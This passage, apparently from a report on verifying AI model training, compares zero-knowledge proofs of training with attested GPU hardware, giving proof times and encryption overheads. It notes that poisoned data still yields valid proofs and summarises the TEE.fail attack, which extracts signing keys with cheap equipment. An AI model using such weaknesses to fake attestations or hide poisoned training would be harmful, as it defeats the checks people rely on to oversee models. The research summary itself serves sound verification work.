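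The main obstacle is the time it takes to make the proof. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tested on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Each training step used 16 pictures and took about 15 minutes to prove, although checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 104 days.

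Proofs that a finished model produced a certain output now work for larger models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports producing one in under 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights. This does not make proofs of training practical for models of that size, because training involves more calculation per example and many more examples.

A zero-knowledge proof also does not show that the training data are harmless. If the committed dataset is poisoned, a correct training run on it still produces a valid proof.

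### Attested hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. The processor can sign a statement identifying the program and its inputs. C2PA and Sharif both allow these signed statements in their records.

Users have to trust the processor's manufacturer in place of the trainer. Liu and Tsai list the assumptions behind this trust for quantisation, and they also apply to training. The hardware must keep the program isolated, and its statements must be accurate and impossible to forge. Someone must also have checked that the approved program is acceptable, because a signed statement can show that the program ran but not that its method is sound.

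Attested hardware can handle much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested language models with up to 70 billion weights on protected processors. For most typical requests, protection slowed the models by less than 7%.

Protection can make training on several processors much slower, because the processors have to encrypt the data they exchange. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that training steps on four protected processors took eight times as long on average as on unprotected ones, and up to 41.6 times as long for one model. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors can encrypt these exchanges in hardware, and the company reports nearly the same speed with protection as without it.

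Someone with physical access may be able to defeat the protection. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used equipment costing less than $1,000 to observe traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign their statements, and showed that the attack could also undermine Nvidia's protected processors. This is a serious problem when trainers use their own machines, because a dishonest trainer already has the access the attack requires.
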